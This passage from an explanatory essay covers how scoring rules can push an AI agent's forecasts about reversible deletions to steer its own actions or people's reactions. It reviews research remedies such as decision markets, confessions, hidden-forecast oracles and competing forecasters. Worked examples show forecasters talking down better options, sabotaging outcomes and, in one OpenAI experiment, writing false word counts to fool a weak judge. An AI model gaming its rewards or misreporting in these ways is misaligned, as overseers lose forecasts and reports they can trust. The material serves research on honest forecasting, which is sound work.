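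When more than one forecast would come true, Bengio and colleagues assign the choice to the surrounding software rather than the predictor. The software must use explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the safer forecast. With a criterion that favours restored folders, it would choose 0.9, but only if it had evidence that a forecast of 0.9 would also come true. An agent that has only worked under a forecast of 0.05 has no record of what happens when it tries to restore folders.

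## Choosing actions by conditional forecasts

The agent tried to restore folders only after a forecast of at least 0.5, so a single number both predicted the outcome and determined what the agent did. A developer can separate these roles by asking for a conditional forecast for each option, meaning a forecast of what will happen if the agent takes that option. Software then picks the option with the best forecast, and the developer scores that forecast once the outcome is known. This scheme is a decision market, even with only one forecaster. The idea goes back to a 1999 article by the economist Robin Hanson, who recounts its history in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*.

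In Hanson's version, people bet on each option separately. A company choosing between two programmers, A and B, runs one market on whether A would finish a project on time and another on whether B would. It hires the one with the higher forecast and settles the bets on that programmer when the project ends. It cancels the bets on the other, because nobody will know how that person would have done.

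Cancelling those bets gives experts a reason to lie. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which the current forecasts are 60% for A and 80% for B, but an expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. The market pays for improvements on the previous forecast. If the expert is honest, the company hires B, and the expert earns nothing because they didn't improve B's forecast. If the expert instead raises A's forecast to 70% and pushes B's below that, the company hires A and the expert is paid for correcting A's forecast.

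### Talking down the better option

*Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) was the first formal analysis of this incentive. Its example has two options, which succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25. On the server, these could be two archive stores, one that returns half the folders sent to it and one that returns a quarter. The agent forecasts the chance of recovery for each store, and software sends the folder to the store with the higher forecast. An engineer tries to restore the folder the next morning.

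| | Honest forecasts | Better store talked down |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the better store | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Forecast for the worse store | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Store that receives the folder | Better | Worse |
| Chance of recovery | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average logarithmic score | −0.69 | −0.56 |
| Average Brier penalty | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The agent scores better under both rules by giving a false forecast, because a chance of 0.25 is easier to forecast than a coin toss. The false forecast of 0.2 is never scored, since no folder goes to that store. A developer who checked the log would find that the agent always forecasts 0.25, correctly, while three in four folders stay lost.

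As in the traffic example, the agent would not need to lie if it made the choice itself. Giving the choice to software may therefore be worse if people also read the forecasts for other purposes.

Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make it strictly best to forecast every option honestly. With one forecaster, this is because the agent can lower its forecast for the worse store from 0.25 to 0.1 without changing where the folder goes, so its score stays the same. A scoring rule can still get a single forecaster to name the best option honestly. But in a market where experts revise the forecasts in turn, no rule can make honesty strictly best, even for an expert who thinks only about the current revision.

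### Taking every option some of the time

Chen and colleagues found a way around this result by changing how the decision maker chooses. The decision maker picks at random, giving each option a some probability d_a, and divides the score by that probability. If s_a is the average score of the forecast for option a under an ordinary proper scoring rule, the forecaster's overall average is

Σ d_a × (s_a / d_a) = Σ s_a

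The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the choice. It does best to forecast each option honestly, as if someone were going to test them all. With the two stores and the logarithmic score, honest forecasts score −1.26 on average (about −0.69 for one store and −0.56 for the other). Lowering the forecast for the better store to 0.2 reduces the average to −1.48, however likely the software is to use each store.

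They also proved that a scheme can make honest reporting strictly best only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If two forecasters disagree only about an option that the decision maker will certainly not take, any given report earns both of them the same average score. Their honest reports differ, so they cannot both be uniquely best.

Permanent deletion might be one of the options on the server. If the software picks it 1% of the time, the developer has to multiply the score for that option's forecast by 100. Suppose an agent gives permanent deletion a 0.3 chance of being reversible when the true chance is 0. Its Brier penalty for this mistake is then 9 in one decision out of a hundred and zero in the rest. The developer can apply the penalty only if the software is allowed to permanently delete a folder.

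That costs an average of $20 per decision for a folder worth $2,000, which the developer might accept, but $50,000 for a production database worth $5 million. Cutting the probability to 0.01% reduces the database's average cost to $500, but it raises the weight to 10,000, and the developer waits an average of 10,000 decisions for a single label. Chen and colleagues show that the largest possible payment to the forecasters grows without limit as the probability of an option approaches zero.

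The decision maker uses this relationship to find the smallest probability that a budget allows, dividing the largest unweighted payment that an option could require by the budget. For example, suppose each forecast starts at 0.5 and the forecaster is paid for reducing the Brier penalty. A forecaster who moves a forecast to certainty and is right earns 0.25 points, so with a budget of 25 points every option needs a probability of at least 1%. With three options, the preferred one can have a probability of up to 98%. If the minimum probabilities add up to more than 100%, the budget is too small for any such rule.

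*Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that moves the risk of large payments to a third party. The insurance protects the developer's budget but doesn't prevent the random deletions.

A decision maker may not keep to a random choice. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager who has to risk hiring the slower programmer is "simply not credible", because once the forecasts are in, the manager will want to hire the faster one. Software can keep such a commitment more easily. The harder problem on the server is the damage a bad random pick can do. Forecasts of reversibility matter most when nobody can undo a bad pick, which is also when choosing at random is riskiest.

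Bad random choices do no real damage in a simulation. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) used this kind of scoring to train simulated agents that each held part of the information needed to choose well. The scores let the agents learn to solve the problem.

A developer could also take permanent deletion off the list and choose at random among the remaining options. The agent would then have good reason to forecast the results of those options honestly, but not the results of deletion. The developer should therefore not use the agent's forecast about deletion to put deletion back on the list later.

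### Paying the forecaster a share of the result

*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) keeps the decision maker's choice certain and changes what the forecaster is paid for. An expert recommends an action and forecasts its result, and the decision maker always follows the recommendation. Paying the expert for accuracy with the Brier score would encourage them to recommend predictable actions, even bad ones, just as the score led the agent to delete the folder permanently.

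Their remedy is to pay the expert in proportion to the decision maker's utility, much as a company might pay an adviser in shares. Take the three ways to free the disk, and suppose that losing the folder does 0.6 of damage. An agent that receives a tenth of the developer's utility would compare them as follows:

| Action | Task value | Chance of losing the folder | Developer's expected utility | Agent's expected pay |
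|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to untested store | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.056 |
| Delete permanently | 0.70 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Copy first | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.060 |

The agent recommends copying, which is also best for the developer. Predictability earns it nothing in itself.

A fixed share gives the agent no reason to state an accurate forecast, because its pay depends only on which action it recommends. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore let the expert buy shares at a rising price. The expert keeps buying until the next share costs as much as the expert thinks it is worth, and the stopping point reveals that estimate. In a simple version, an agent that states an expected utility of m receives m shares and pays m²/2 for them. If the utility turns out to be u, it earns

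mu − m²/2

On average this is highest when m is the true expected utility. As long as expected utilities are positive, it is also higher for better actions, so the agent still recommends the best one.

If the developer cares only about recovery, then u is the label y, m is the forecast q, and the formula gives a reward of qy − q²/2. This is exactly half of y − (q − y)², the reward that Damani and colleagues used to train language models. Their reward fits this theory because the models' only task was to answer correctly. In the server example, the developer also wants free disk space, so the label y is only part of the utility u.

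This scheme limits what the expert can be rewarded for reporting. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that a rule which always encourages the best recommendation cannot also strictly reward the expert for information about the outcome beyond its expected utility. When the label is yes-or-no and the values of the task and the damage are known, the expected utility of the recommended action still determines the probability of each label. For example, an expected utility of 0.56 for moving the folder implies a 0.6 chance of recovery.

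That changes if it is possible to recover only part of the folder. Suppose partial recovery does 0.3 of damage. A forecast with a 40% chance of total loss and one with an 80% chance of partial recovery, each with full recovery otherwise, both give an average damage of 0.24. The agent therefore earns the same on average whichever it reports, although an administrator would prepare differently for each. The developer also learns very little about the options the agent did not recommend.

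The scheme also requires the developer to specify the utility. If the developer set the damage from a lost folder below 0.5, the agent would recommend moving it to the untested store. A company with traded shares can use its share price as a proxy for utility, but a folder of old customer exports has no market price.

When several experts advise a decision maker, they must not be allowed to bet against the project, because they would then profit if it failed. The decision maker also cannot pay them according to how much their reports change the decision. Experts must receive the same average payment for any two pieces of evidence that imply the same expected utility, even if only one of them changes the decision.

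### When forecasts for each action stay true

So far, the forecast has affected the outcome only through the choice of action. Boeken and colleagues express this condition with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Every route along the arrows from the forecast to the outcome must pass through the action. If this holds, an accurate forecast for each action always exists. If a route bypasses the action, at least one situation that fits the graph has no accurate forecast.

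Separate forecasts for recovery with and without a snapshot meet this condition, as do the separate Covid-19 forecasts with and without distancing. The engineer who searches more thoroughly after a high forecast is a harder case, because the forecast then affects the label through the search as well as through the choice to delete. A developer could handle this by including the search in the action, so that the agent makes separate forecasts for "delete, then search for an hour" and "delete, then search for five minutes".

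Boeken and colleagues distinguish observational accuracy, which concerns actions the decision maker might take, from counterfactual accuracy, which concerns actions it will not take. The agent that underrated the better store was observationally correct, because its forecast was right for the store that received the folder and wrong only for the unused store.

In other cases, the best-scoring forecast is wrong even about the action taken. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives an example with the same two chances, 0.5 and 0.25. This could happen on the server if the worse store were cheaper and the software used it whenever the forecast for it was at least 0.4. Honest forecasts would send the folder to the better store, for an average Brier penalty of 0.25. If the agent overstated the cheaper store's chance of recovery as 0.4,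 the folder would go there, and the average penalty would fall to 0.1875 + 0.0225 = 0.21.

Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules fail in this way in general, if they make some outcomes easier to forecast than others and nothing restricts how the forecasts determine the action. They mention competition between forecasters as one way out. Another is to assume that the decision maker always takes the action with the highest forecast utility, and to score the forecaster by

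U + Δ × S′

Here U is the utility that the decision maker obtains, S′ is a proper score for the action taken, and both lie between 0 and 1. The weight Δ must be smaller than the gap in expected utility between any two actions, which is the safe forecast weight again, now applied to advice. With the two stores, the gap is 0.25 if a recovered folder is worth 1 and a lost one 0. Set Δ to 0.2 and let S′ be 1 minus the Brier penalty:

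- Honest forecasts earn 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65.
- Talking down the better store earns 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125 = 0.41.

The utility term now decides which store the agent favours, and the accuracy term makes an honest forecast for that store strictly best. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that accuracy beyond the expected utility cannot earn extra reward, but their theorem covers every belief an expert might hold, including near-ties. Boeken and colleagues assume that near-ties do not occur, so the two results do not conflict.

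In the disk-space example with 0.6 of damage, however, copying beats moving by only 0.04. A Δ of 0.03 would be safe, but a forecast off by 0.1 would then lower the average reward by just 0.0003, which would hardly affect training. The agent also still has no strict incentive to forecast accurately for actions it doesn't take.

### Errors that no label corrects

Honest agents can also end up with bad forecasts, because most labels come from actions that somebody took. Suppose a company's old backup store successfully restores 1,000 kinds of folder 95% of the time and another 1,000 kinds half the time. The agent runs three test restores for each kind and skips the fresh backup only if all three work.

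At least one test will fail for about 143 of the reliable kinds. From then on, the agent will make a fresh backup before each deletion and restore from that, so it will never test the old store again or discover its mistake. All three tests will succeed for about 125 of the unreliable kinds, and the agent will delete those folders without a backup. About half of them can't be restored, so the agent will soon lower its forecast. Over time, nearly all the remaining mistakes will be pessimistic.

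These mistakes may be acceptable if a backup is cheap. At the earlier prices, an unnecessary backup costs $250 and prevents an expected loss of $100, so a pessimistic mistake wastes $150 per deletion. An optimistic mistake costs $750 per deletion while it lasts. Pessimistic mistakes can do more harm when the alternative is to do nothing. An agent that wrongly thinks nobody can roll back a security update might leave a server unprotected for years, and its log would contain no evidence against the forecast.

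A market with many experts has some protection against this, because an expert who knows that an option is better than its forecast can push the forecast up, get the option chosen and collect the reward. An agent that knows only what is in its own log can't do this. Chen and colleagues' random choice would produce the missing labels, and dividing by the probability of choosing each option is a standard statistical correction for how often it comes up. But random choice requires someone to take the actions that the agent believes are irreversible.

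### Finding a backup before deleting

Even many correct labels can mislead a forecaster. Suppose a company has 200 servers. Half have backups, from which 95% of deleted folders can be recovered. The other half have none, so deleted folders are lost. A careful agent deletes a folder only if it finds a backup. Its log shows 100 deletions and 95 recoveries.

The developer trains a forecaster on this log, which records the deletions and their results but not the search for a backup. The forecaster learns that 95% of deletions are reversible. Another agent relies on this and deletes a folder from each of the 200 servers without looking. Only 95 come back, because the chance of recovery on a server picked at random is

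0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.475

The forecast implied an expected loss of $100 per folder, too little to justify a $250 backup. The actual expected loss is $1,050.

Statisticians write the chance in the log as P(y = 1 | deletion) and the chance on a random server as P(y = 1 | do(deletion)). The "do" means someone carries out the deletion regardless of the circumstances that usually lead to it. An agent deciding whether to delete needs the second number, given what it knows about the server, but the careful agent's log contains only the first.

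### Do conditional markets measure causes?

Writers on decision markets have argued about this difference for years. Anders_H (2015) argued in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* that market prices estimate the wrong kind of probability, so a society that relied on them could make the wrong decision. The blogger Dynomight (2025) made the argument again in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (futarchy is Hanson's name for government by decision markets), using an example from medicine. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that vitamin D itself may help only a little. Someone betting on whether a person will survive should consider that person's vitamin D level, even if the vitamin does nothing.

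Dynomight uses an example with two coins to argue that the problem remains even if the market itself makes the decision, though futarchy's supporters might hope otherwise. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. When the market closes, the organisers flip the coin with the higher price and refund the contracts on the other.

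Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B if they expect to learn which kind it is before the close. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse and they will get their money back. If it always lands heads, they will win. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed which kind B was 24 hours before the close. In Dynomight's account, quoted by Hanson, traders priced B far above A. But by the close, everyone knew what B was and the prices were right.

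Dynomight then designed a version in which the error can last until the decision. Each day there is a one-in-thirty chance that the market closes and an equal chance that the organisers reveal the truth about B, so either is equally likely to happen first. If the market closes first, the organisers flip B and a contract is worth 59 cents on average. If the truth comes out first, the contract pays $1 with probability 0.59, and otherwise the trader gets back the price U. A fair price therefore satisfies

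U = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41U)

which gives about 74 cents. If the market closes before anyone learns the truth, the organisers flip the worse coin. In this example the mistake costs only one percentage point, but the same equation puts B ahead of A whenever its chance of heads is above about 43%. The market could therefore pick an option that is 17 points worse.

Hanson agrees that prices in both versions are badly biased. He replies that in both, new information arrives after traders set a price and before anyone decides. He has called this decision selection bias since at least 2002, when he listed it as a potential problem in his slides for *Conditional Markets*. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices don't reflect. An organisation can avoid this by letting people with inside information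 trade and by making clear exactly when it will decide. If the date is uncertain, it can hold a new market before each possible date, with waiting as one of the options.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how often this works in practice. Hanson gave an example in which a company's board knows more than the traders, and the bias makes the market recommend keeping a chief executive whom the board should dismiss. He designed it as a worst case and found that the problem was rare under other assumptions. Dynomight doubts that traders' information ever matches so closely. Each trader knows something different, so they all learn something new from the final price, even if the market makes the decision.

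A commenter on Dynomight's post replied that this problem mainly affects options that are unlikely to win. A trader can safely overpay for an unlikely option because a refund is likely, unless the bid itself would put the option in the lead. On this view, people should distrust the prices of losing options but could still trust the market's choice of winner. The later coin version shows that the market can also choose the wrong winner, at least if new information might arrive before the decision.

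Changing the payments doesn't solve the problem. Dynomight proved this with an argument close to that of Chen and colleagues. Suppose one forecaster believes that folders deleted from servers without backups are never recovered, and another believes that 60% of them are, because colleagues have copies. For a server picked at random, their forecasts of recovery should be 0.475 and 0.775. But if the agent deletes only where it finds a backup, both forecasters expect 95% of deleted folders to be recovered, so no payment that depends only on deletions that happened can give them a reason to report different forecasts.

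### Sharing information with the forecaster

In the server example, the forecast that scores best depends on whether the agent makes it before or after checking for a backup. Suppose the developer asks for a forecast before anyone checks, and the agent deletes the folder only if it then finds a backup. The developer scores the forecast only if the folder is deleted. A forecast of 0.95 has an average Brier penalty of 0.0475, while a forecast of 0.475, the right answer for a server picked at random, has a penalty of 0.27. The score therefore favors 0.95, which would mislead an agent that deletes without checking.

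If the forecaster sees the result of the search before it makes its forecast, the bias disappears. It can state 0.95 for a server with a backup and 0 for one without, and both forecasts remain correct whatever the agent decides. More generally, the bias disappears when the forecaster knows everything that affects both the decision and the outcome. It doesn't need to know about a coin toss that helps decide the action, because the toss affects whether the folder comes back only through that action.

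This condition is easiest to meet when the same program makes the forecast and acts on it. The program must still make the forecast after its last inspection, and make a new one if it learns anything else before acting. The condition is harder to meet when the forecaster is a separate model that sees only the proposed command, while the agent has spent an hour reading configuration files. Training data must meet it too, because a log that omits what the agent saw can bias the forecaster, even if the forecaster is later used only at the right moment.

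FutureSearch, a forecasting company, lists four conditions under which it considers conditional forecasts to be causal. A specific person must be making the decision, that person must supply the context, the decision must be soon, and it must be hard to reverse. The last condition probably matters because a decision-maker who can change course may do so in response to new information. A permanent deletion meets this condition particularly well.

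Random choice can remove the bias when information is hard to share. Hanson suggests that an organisation randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise have adopted, which usually does less harm than adopting proposals it would have rejected. A commenter on his post asked whether the bets would also have to depend on the decision being random. Hanson says only that the rejections should give good estimates of what happens without a change, and that estimates for adopted changes could still be biased.

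If an agent deletes files, randomly cancelling 5% of its deletions is safe because the folder stays where it is, but this gives no label for whether the deletion could have been undone. To get such labels, the developer would have to carry out some deletions that the agent had rejected.

Sharing information does not produce those labels either. If the developer adds the search for a backup to the careful agent's log, a forecaster trained on it can learn the correct forecast of 0.95 for servers with backups. The log contains no deletions on the other 100 servers, so the forecast of 0 for them has to come from knowing how the company stores its files.

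## Ways to score forecasts without steering the action

Random choice and utility-based scores each solve part of the problem, but random choice requires the developer to carry out some bad actions, and utility-based scores require the developer to put a value on every outcome. Other methods keep an ordinary forecast score and change whose reward includes it, which forecasts are scored, or where the label comes from. A score can distort four things: the agent's choice of action, its behavior after the forecast, the reactions of people who read the forecast, and the labels used for retraining. None of the methods below protects all four by itself in every case.

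### Separate rewards for the forecast and the action

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training can apply different rewards to different stretches of tokens. In the server example, training would apply only the task reward and any direct reversibility reward to the tokens that choose and carry out the deletion, and only the forecast score to the tokens that state the forecast. If w is zero, the agent then moves the folder to the untested store for its task value of 0.80, however large λ is.

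Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained the model Qwen3-8B in this way. The model works through a problem, answers it and then states its confidence. On five sets of maths problems, the average results were:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, with a stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.37 |
| Correctness only, plus a small classifier | 60.4% | 0.27 |
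| RLCR (one combined reward) | 56.5% | 0.14 |
| Separate rewards | 60.8% | 0.13 |
| Separate rewards, with the separation removed | 57.3% | 0.26 |

Separating the rewards seems to help, but how much depends on the comparison. RLCR was 4.3 percentage points less accurate than training with separate rewards, but only 0.9 points less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone when that model also had to state its confidence.

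The confidence reward can itself distort forecasts, because it penalizes the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a target. The target mixes the label with the share of right answers in eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose the mix is equal and an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right. The target is then 0.8 if the answer is right and 0.3 if it is wrong, and the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 0.8. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to honest forecasts, but their proof assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, which the absolute gap is not. On the server, an agent with this reward would state 0.9 for a true chance of 0.8 and skip a backup worth taking. Squaring the gap would fix this, because the model would then do best by stating the average target, which is 0.6 in the first example.

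An agent that deletes files has to state its forecast before it acts. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence first, again with separate rewards for the confidence and the answer. They scored the confidence by the squared difference between it and the success rate over a group of attempts. Training a 3-billion-parameter model only on maths reduced its calibration error from 0.54 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions.

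Averaging over a group also weakens a forecast's effect on its own label. If a low forecast leads the model to botch the next attempt, the target for a group of eight moves by at most an eighth. A developer could get the same benefit by running the same deletion on eight test servers, but a live server provides only one result.

Even with separate rewards, the forecast and the action can share weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts), so an update meant for the forecast can change the action. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained first for accuracy and then for confidence may start to refuse or evade questions. They train both together so that the reward for correctness preserves the answers. Damani and colleagues saw no such damage when they applied the score only to the analysis and the confidence, so the risk probably depends on the training set-up. A forecaster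 with its own weights, like their classifier, avoids this risk.

Even with separate weights, there is a second way that scoring forecasts can affect the action. If the agent tries to restore a folder only after a forecast of at least 0.5, policy-gradient training of the forecast tokens can still favour 0.05 over 0.9, as before. The folders then stay lost, even though the action tokens were never rewarded for accuracy. To prevent this, the developer has to settle the action before asking for the forecast, or hide the forecast from the part of the agent that acts.

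### Rewarding an honest report afterwards

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a similar separation for reports on past conduct. After the main answer, the model writes a "confession" that lists what the answer should have done and whether it did so. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a test can therefore be rewarded for admitting that it cheated without losing its reward for the test.

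OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If it misbehaved half the time, it would have failed to admit about 9% of its misconduct.

In another experiment, the same weak judge scored both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write sentences with a set number of words, which the judge could not count reliably. The model learned to write false word counts after its sentences, and the judge got worse at spotting failures. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that a true admission is easier to write and to check than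 an elaborate lie. Even if a lie fools the judge half the time, a true confession gets more reward on average if the judge accepts it more than half the time.

A confession could improve the agent's log, although it comes too late to inform the decision to delete a folder and is not a probability scored against an outcome. The developer could ask whether the agent searched for a backup, overwrote a leftover copy or attempted a restore. Earlier examples went wrong because the log lacked these facts. This use is an inference. It is also limited, because OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from genuine confusion. An agent that wrongly believes the store is empty would probably report that in good faith.

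Here too, the rewards are separate but the weights are shared. Barak and colleagues consider the shared weights an advantage because the confessing model can draw on the internal reasoning behind its answer. In forecasting, the same access makes it easier for the agent to coordinate its forecasts with its actions.

### Scoring only hidden forecasts

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed to score a forecast only when nobody sees it. An oracle in this sense is an AI system that can do nothing except answer questions. Their counterfactual oracle writes its answer, and a random draw then usually shows the answer to its users. In those cases the oracle earns nothing. Now and then the draw hides the answer instead, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and pays the score. If E is the event that the answer stays hidden, the oracle does best to state

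P(y = 1 | E)

which is the chance of the outcome when nobody reads the forecast. The forecast cannot change this chance, so the usual proof for proper scoring rules applies again.

This fixes the example in which staff take a snapshot only after a forecast below 0.5, so the agent did best by stating 0.5. When the forecast is hidden, staff do nothing and the chance of recovery is 0.2, so the forecaster states 0.2. When staff see that forecast, they take a snapshot and save the folder. Every folder with a visible forecast of 0.2 is therefore recovered, so a developer can check the forecaster's calibration only on the hidden forecasts.

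Armstrong and O'Rourke tested learning only from hidden forecasts, using a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For example, a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6, whereas a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true. A forecast that ignores readers' reactions is therefore suited to deciding whether a folder needs a backup, but not to predicting how many folders will come back.

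The hidden cases have to include real tests. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if somebody tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. On the server, the developer has to carry out some deletions without the snapshot that a forecast could prompt. If the developer hides one forecast in a hundred and no snapshot follows, the expected loss is 0.8 × $2,000 = $1,600 per hidden case, or $16 averaged over all deletions. Ten thousand deletions then give only a hundred labels. The developer also must not ask a second forecaster the same question when the first forecast is hidden, because the first would then predict a world in which somebody reads the second.

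*Counterfactual planning* removes the need to hide any forecasts in the real world. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the forecast is hidden only in the world model the oracle uses for planning. The quality of the forecast then depends on how well that model predicts what people would do without a forecast.

Hiding the forecast from people is not enough if the forecaster also acts. The agent knows its own forecast and can still score better in the hidden cases by choosing predictable actions. Since it cannot tell in advance which cases will be hidden, the score affects all its choices, with a weight of λ times the chance of hiding. At λ = 1 and a 5% chance, moving the folder is worth 0.788 and permanent deletion 0.70, so the agent moves it. But if a developer raised λ to 20 to make up for the rare labels, the weight would return to 1 and the original problem would return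 with it. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this by shutting the oracle down as soon as it has answered, but an agent that still has to free the disk cannot be shut down at that point. The developer has to give the score to a separate forecaster and keep its forecast from the agent.

Retraining on hidden cases breaks the loop between forecasts and labels if the agent has a fixed rule for what to do without a forecast. In the cutoff example, the forecast becomes 0.9 if the rule is to always try to restore the folder and 0.05 if the rule is to never try.

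### Making forecasters compete

Hudson removes the gain from predictable outcomes by scoring forecasters against each other. Each forecaster gives a forecast for every action and receives its own score minus the average score of the others:

Sᵢ = s(own forecast) − average of s(other forecasts)

Here s is an ordinary strictly proper scoring rule, applied to forecasts for the action taken. With two forecasters, one gains exactly what the other loses. An outcome that is easier to predict raises both ordinary scores equally, so the difference between them stays the same.

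The two archive stores show how this works. They return folders with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25, and a single forecaster gained by talking down the better one. Hudson's main proof uses a decision maker who judges each action by the most favourable forecast anyone gives for it. If both forecasters state 0.25 for the worse store, the Brier score gives these results:

| First forecast for better store | Second forecast for better store | Store used | First forecaster's average score |
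|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Better | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Better | −0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Worse | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | Better | +0.09 |

If both forecasters understate the better store, either can gain 0.09 by telling the truth. Overstating the worse store fails too. If both give it 0.6, the folder goes there, and a forecaster who switches to the true 0.25 gains 0.35², or about 0.12. Hudson proves that the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium (a set of forecasts that no forecaster can gain by changing alone). With two forecasters, this also holds if the decision maker averages their forecasts and maximizes expected utility.

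Forecasters have less incentive to be accurate about actions that nobody takes. They gain nothing by lying about these actions, but they also aren't penalized for small errors. Hudson shows that if the decision maker chooses partly at random, honesty is strictly best for every action with a chance of being taken. Unlike the single-forecaster scheme of Chen and colleagues, this one never requires the decision maker to risk an action, such as permanent deletion, that would be unacceptable if the true chances were known.

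A uniqueness theorem limits the alternatives among symmetric scoring rules, which treat all outcomes, actions and forecasters alike. A symmetric rule that makes honesty about the chosen action strictly best, and leads to the best action whatever the decision maker prefers, must have Hudson's form, apart from an added term that depends only on the other forecasters' reports. The theorem does not cover utility-based scores, because they favour some outcomes over others. Hudson concludes that incentives for honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident.

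### The experiment with eight actions

Hudson tested the rule in a small simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight numbers describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities of the outcomes. A simulated decision maker with random preferences read the forecasts and usually took the actions that looked best. The training updates included the effect of the forecasting model's predictions on that choice, which made steering as easy to learn as possible.

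The model trained on an ordinary logarithmic score learned to steer the decision maker's choice. It became the most accurate model for the actions actually taken, but its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. The problem reinforced itself because the worse the model's forecast for an action was, the more its score improved when that action wasn't chosen, and steering away from the action then weakened the training signal that would have corrected the forecast.

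Hudson built the competition in two ways. In one, the model competed against an exact copy of itself that was treated as fixed during training. In the other, dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, produced two slightly different forecasts from one model. In both versions, forecasts kept getting more accurate across all actions, and the decision maker did better than with the ordinary score.

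A second experiment started with a model that had already learned to steer. Competing against an exact copy worked about as well as blocking credit for the influence on the choice, which makes sense because the two produce nearly identical updates. The dropout version removed the steering significantly faster and more fully than blocking credit did, but its lead over the exact copy was not statistically significant. These results are good evidence that the rule works in training, but the forecasters tested could influence the world only through their forecasts.

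### When a competing forecaster can also act

Competition protects much less when one forecaster is the agent that deletes the folder. Suppose the agent states a and its rival states b, both under the Brier score. A label of 1 is then worth this much more to the agent than a label of 0:

λ(2a − 1) − λ(2b − 1) = 2λ(a − b)

If the agent and the rival agree, the agent gains nothing by changing the label. But if the agent states 0.1 and the rival 0.6, the agent gains λ when the folder stays lost, compared with 0.8λ under the ordinary score. The gain can reach 2λ, so a direct reversibility reward would have to be at least 2λ to rule out sabotage, twice as much as before.

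The choice of action also depends on what the rival knows. If the agent forecasts honestly and the rival states r for an action with a true chance of p, the agent's average reward with w = 0 is

v + λ(r − p)²

An equally informed rival states r = p, so the second term disappears and the agent chooses by task value alone. An uninformed rival that always states 0.5 leaves the original incentive intact, because (0.5 − p)² equals 0.25 − p(1 − p). With this rival and λ = 1, moving the folder earns 0.81, copying it 0.85 and deleting it permanently 0.95.

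The agent can gain by surprising its rival. If the rival forecasts 0.9 on the assumption that the agent will use the recycle area, the agent can erase the folder outright, forecast 0 and gain 0.81λ. The rival therefore needs to see the exact command and everything the agent has learned before forecasting.

Hudson's proofs assume that all forecasters know the true chances, leaving weaker assumptions to future work. Hudson is less worried about differences in information when both forecasters belong to the same model, and the dropout experiment did not produce dishonest forecasts. But dropout creates random differences, whereas an agent that has chosen how to delete a folder has a plan the other forecaster doesn't know.

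People who react directly to a forecast raise another difficulty. In the earlier example, the accurate forecast is 0.3 and the slope is 0.2. If people read only one of the two forecasts and the rival states 0.3, the forecaster they read no longer gains by stating 0.233, because the more predictable outcome helps both equally. But if the slope is above 0.5, that forecaster can gain by moving the outcome away from the rival's forecast. Retraining also remains a problem, since two forecasters that learn from the same misleading log can both state 0.05 and neither will correct the other.

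### Paying a flat fee and auditing

An audit checks the forecast instead of waiting for the outcome. Chan adds an audit to the simple model in which people's reactions pull the true chance towards the forecast. The forecaster receives a penalty that grows, on average, with the gap between the forecast q and the true chance p.

A fine on top of a proper score never makes honesty exactly best unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1. Near the truth, a small lie adds almost nothing to the fine, while the gain from steering grows in proportion to the lie. Suppose the average fine is m(q − p)², and α is the strength of people's reactions. For the Brier score, Chan's solution becomes

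q = p + α(2p − 1)/(2m + 2 − 4α)

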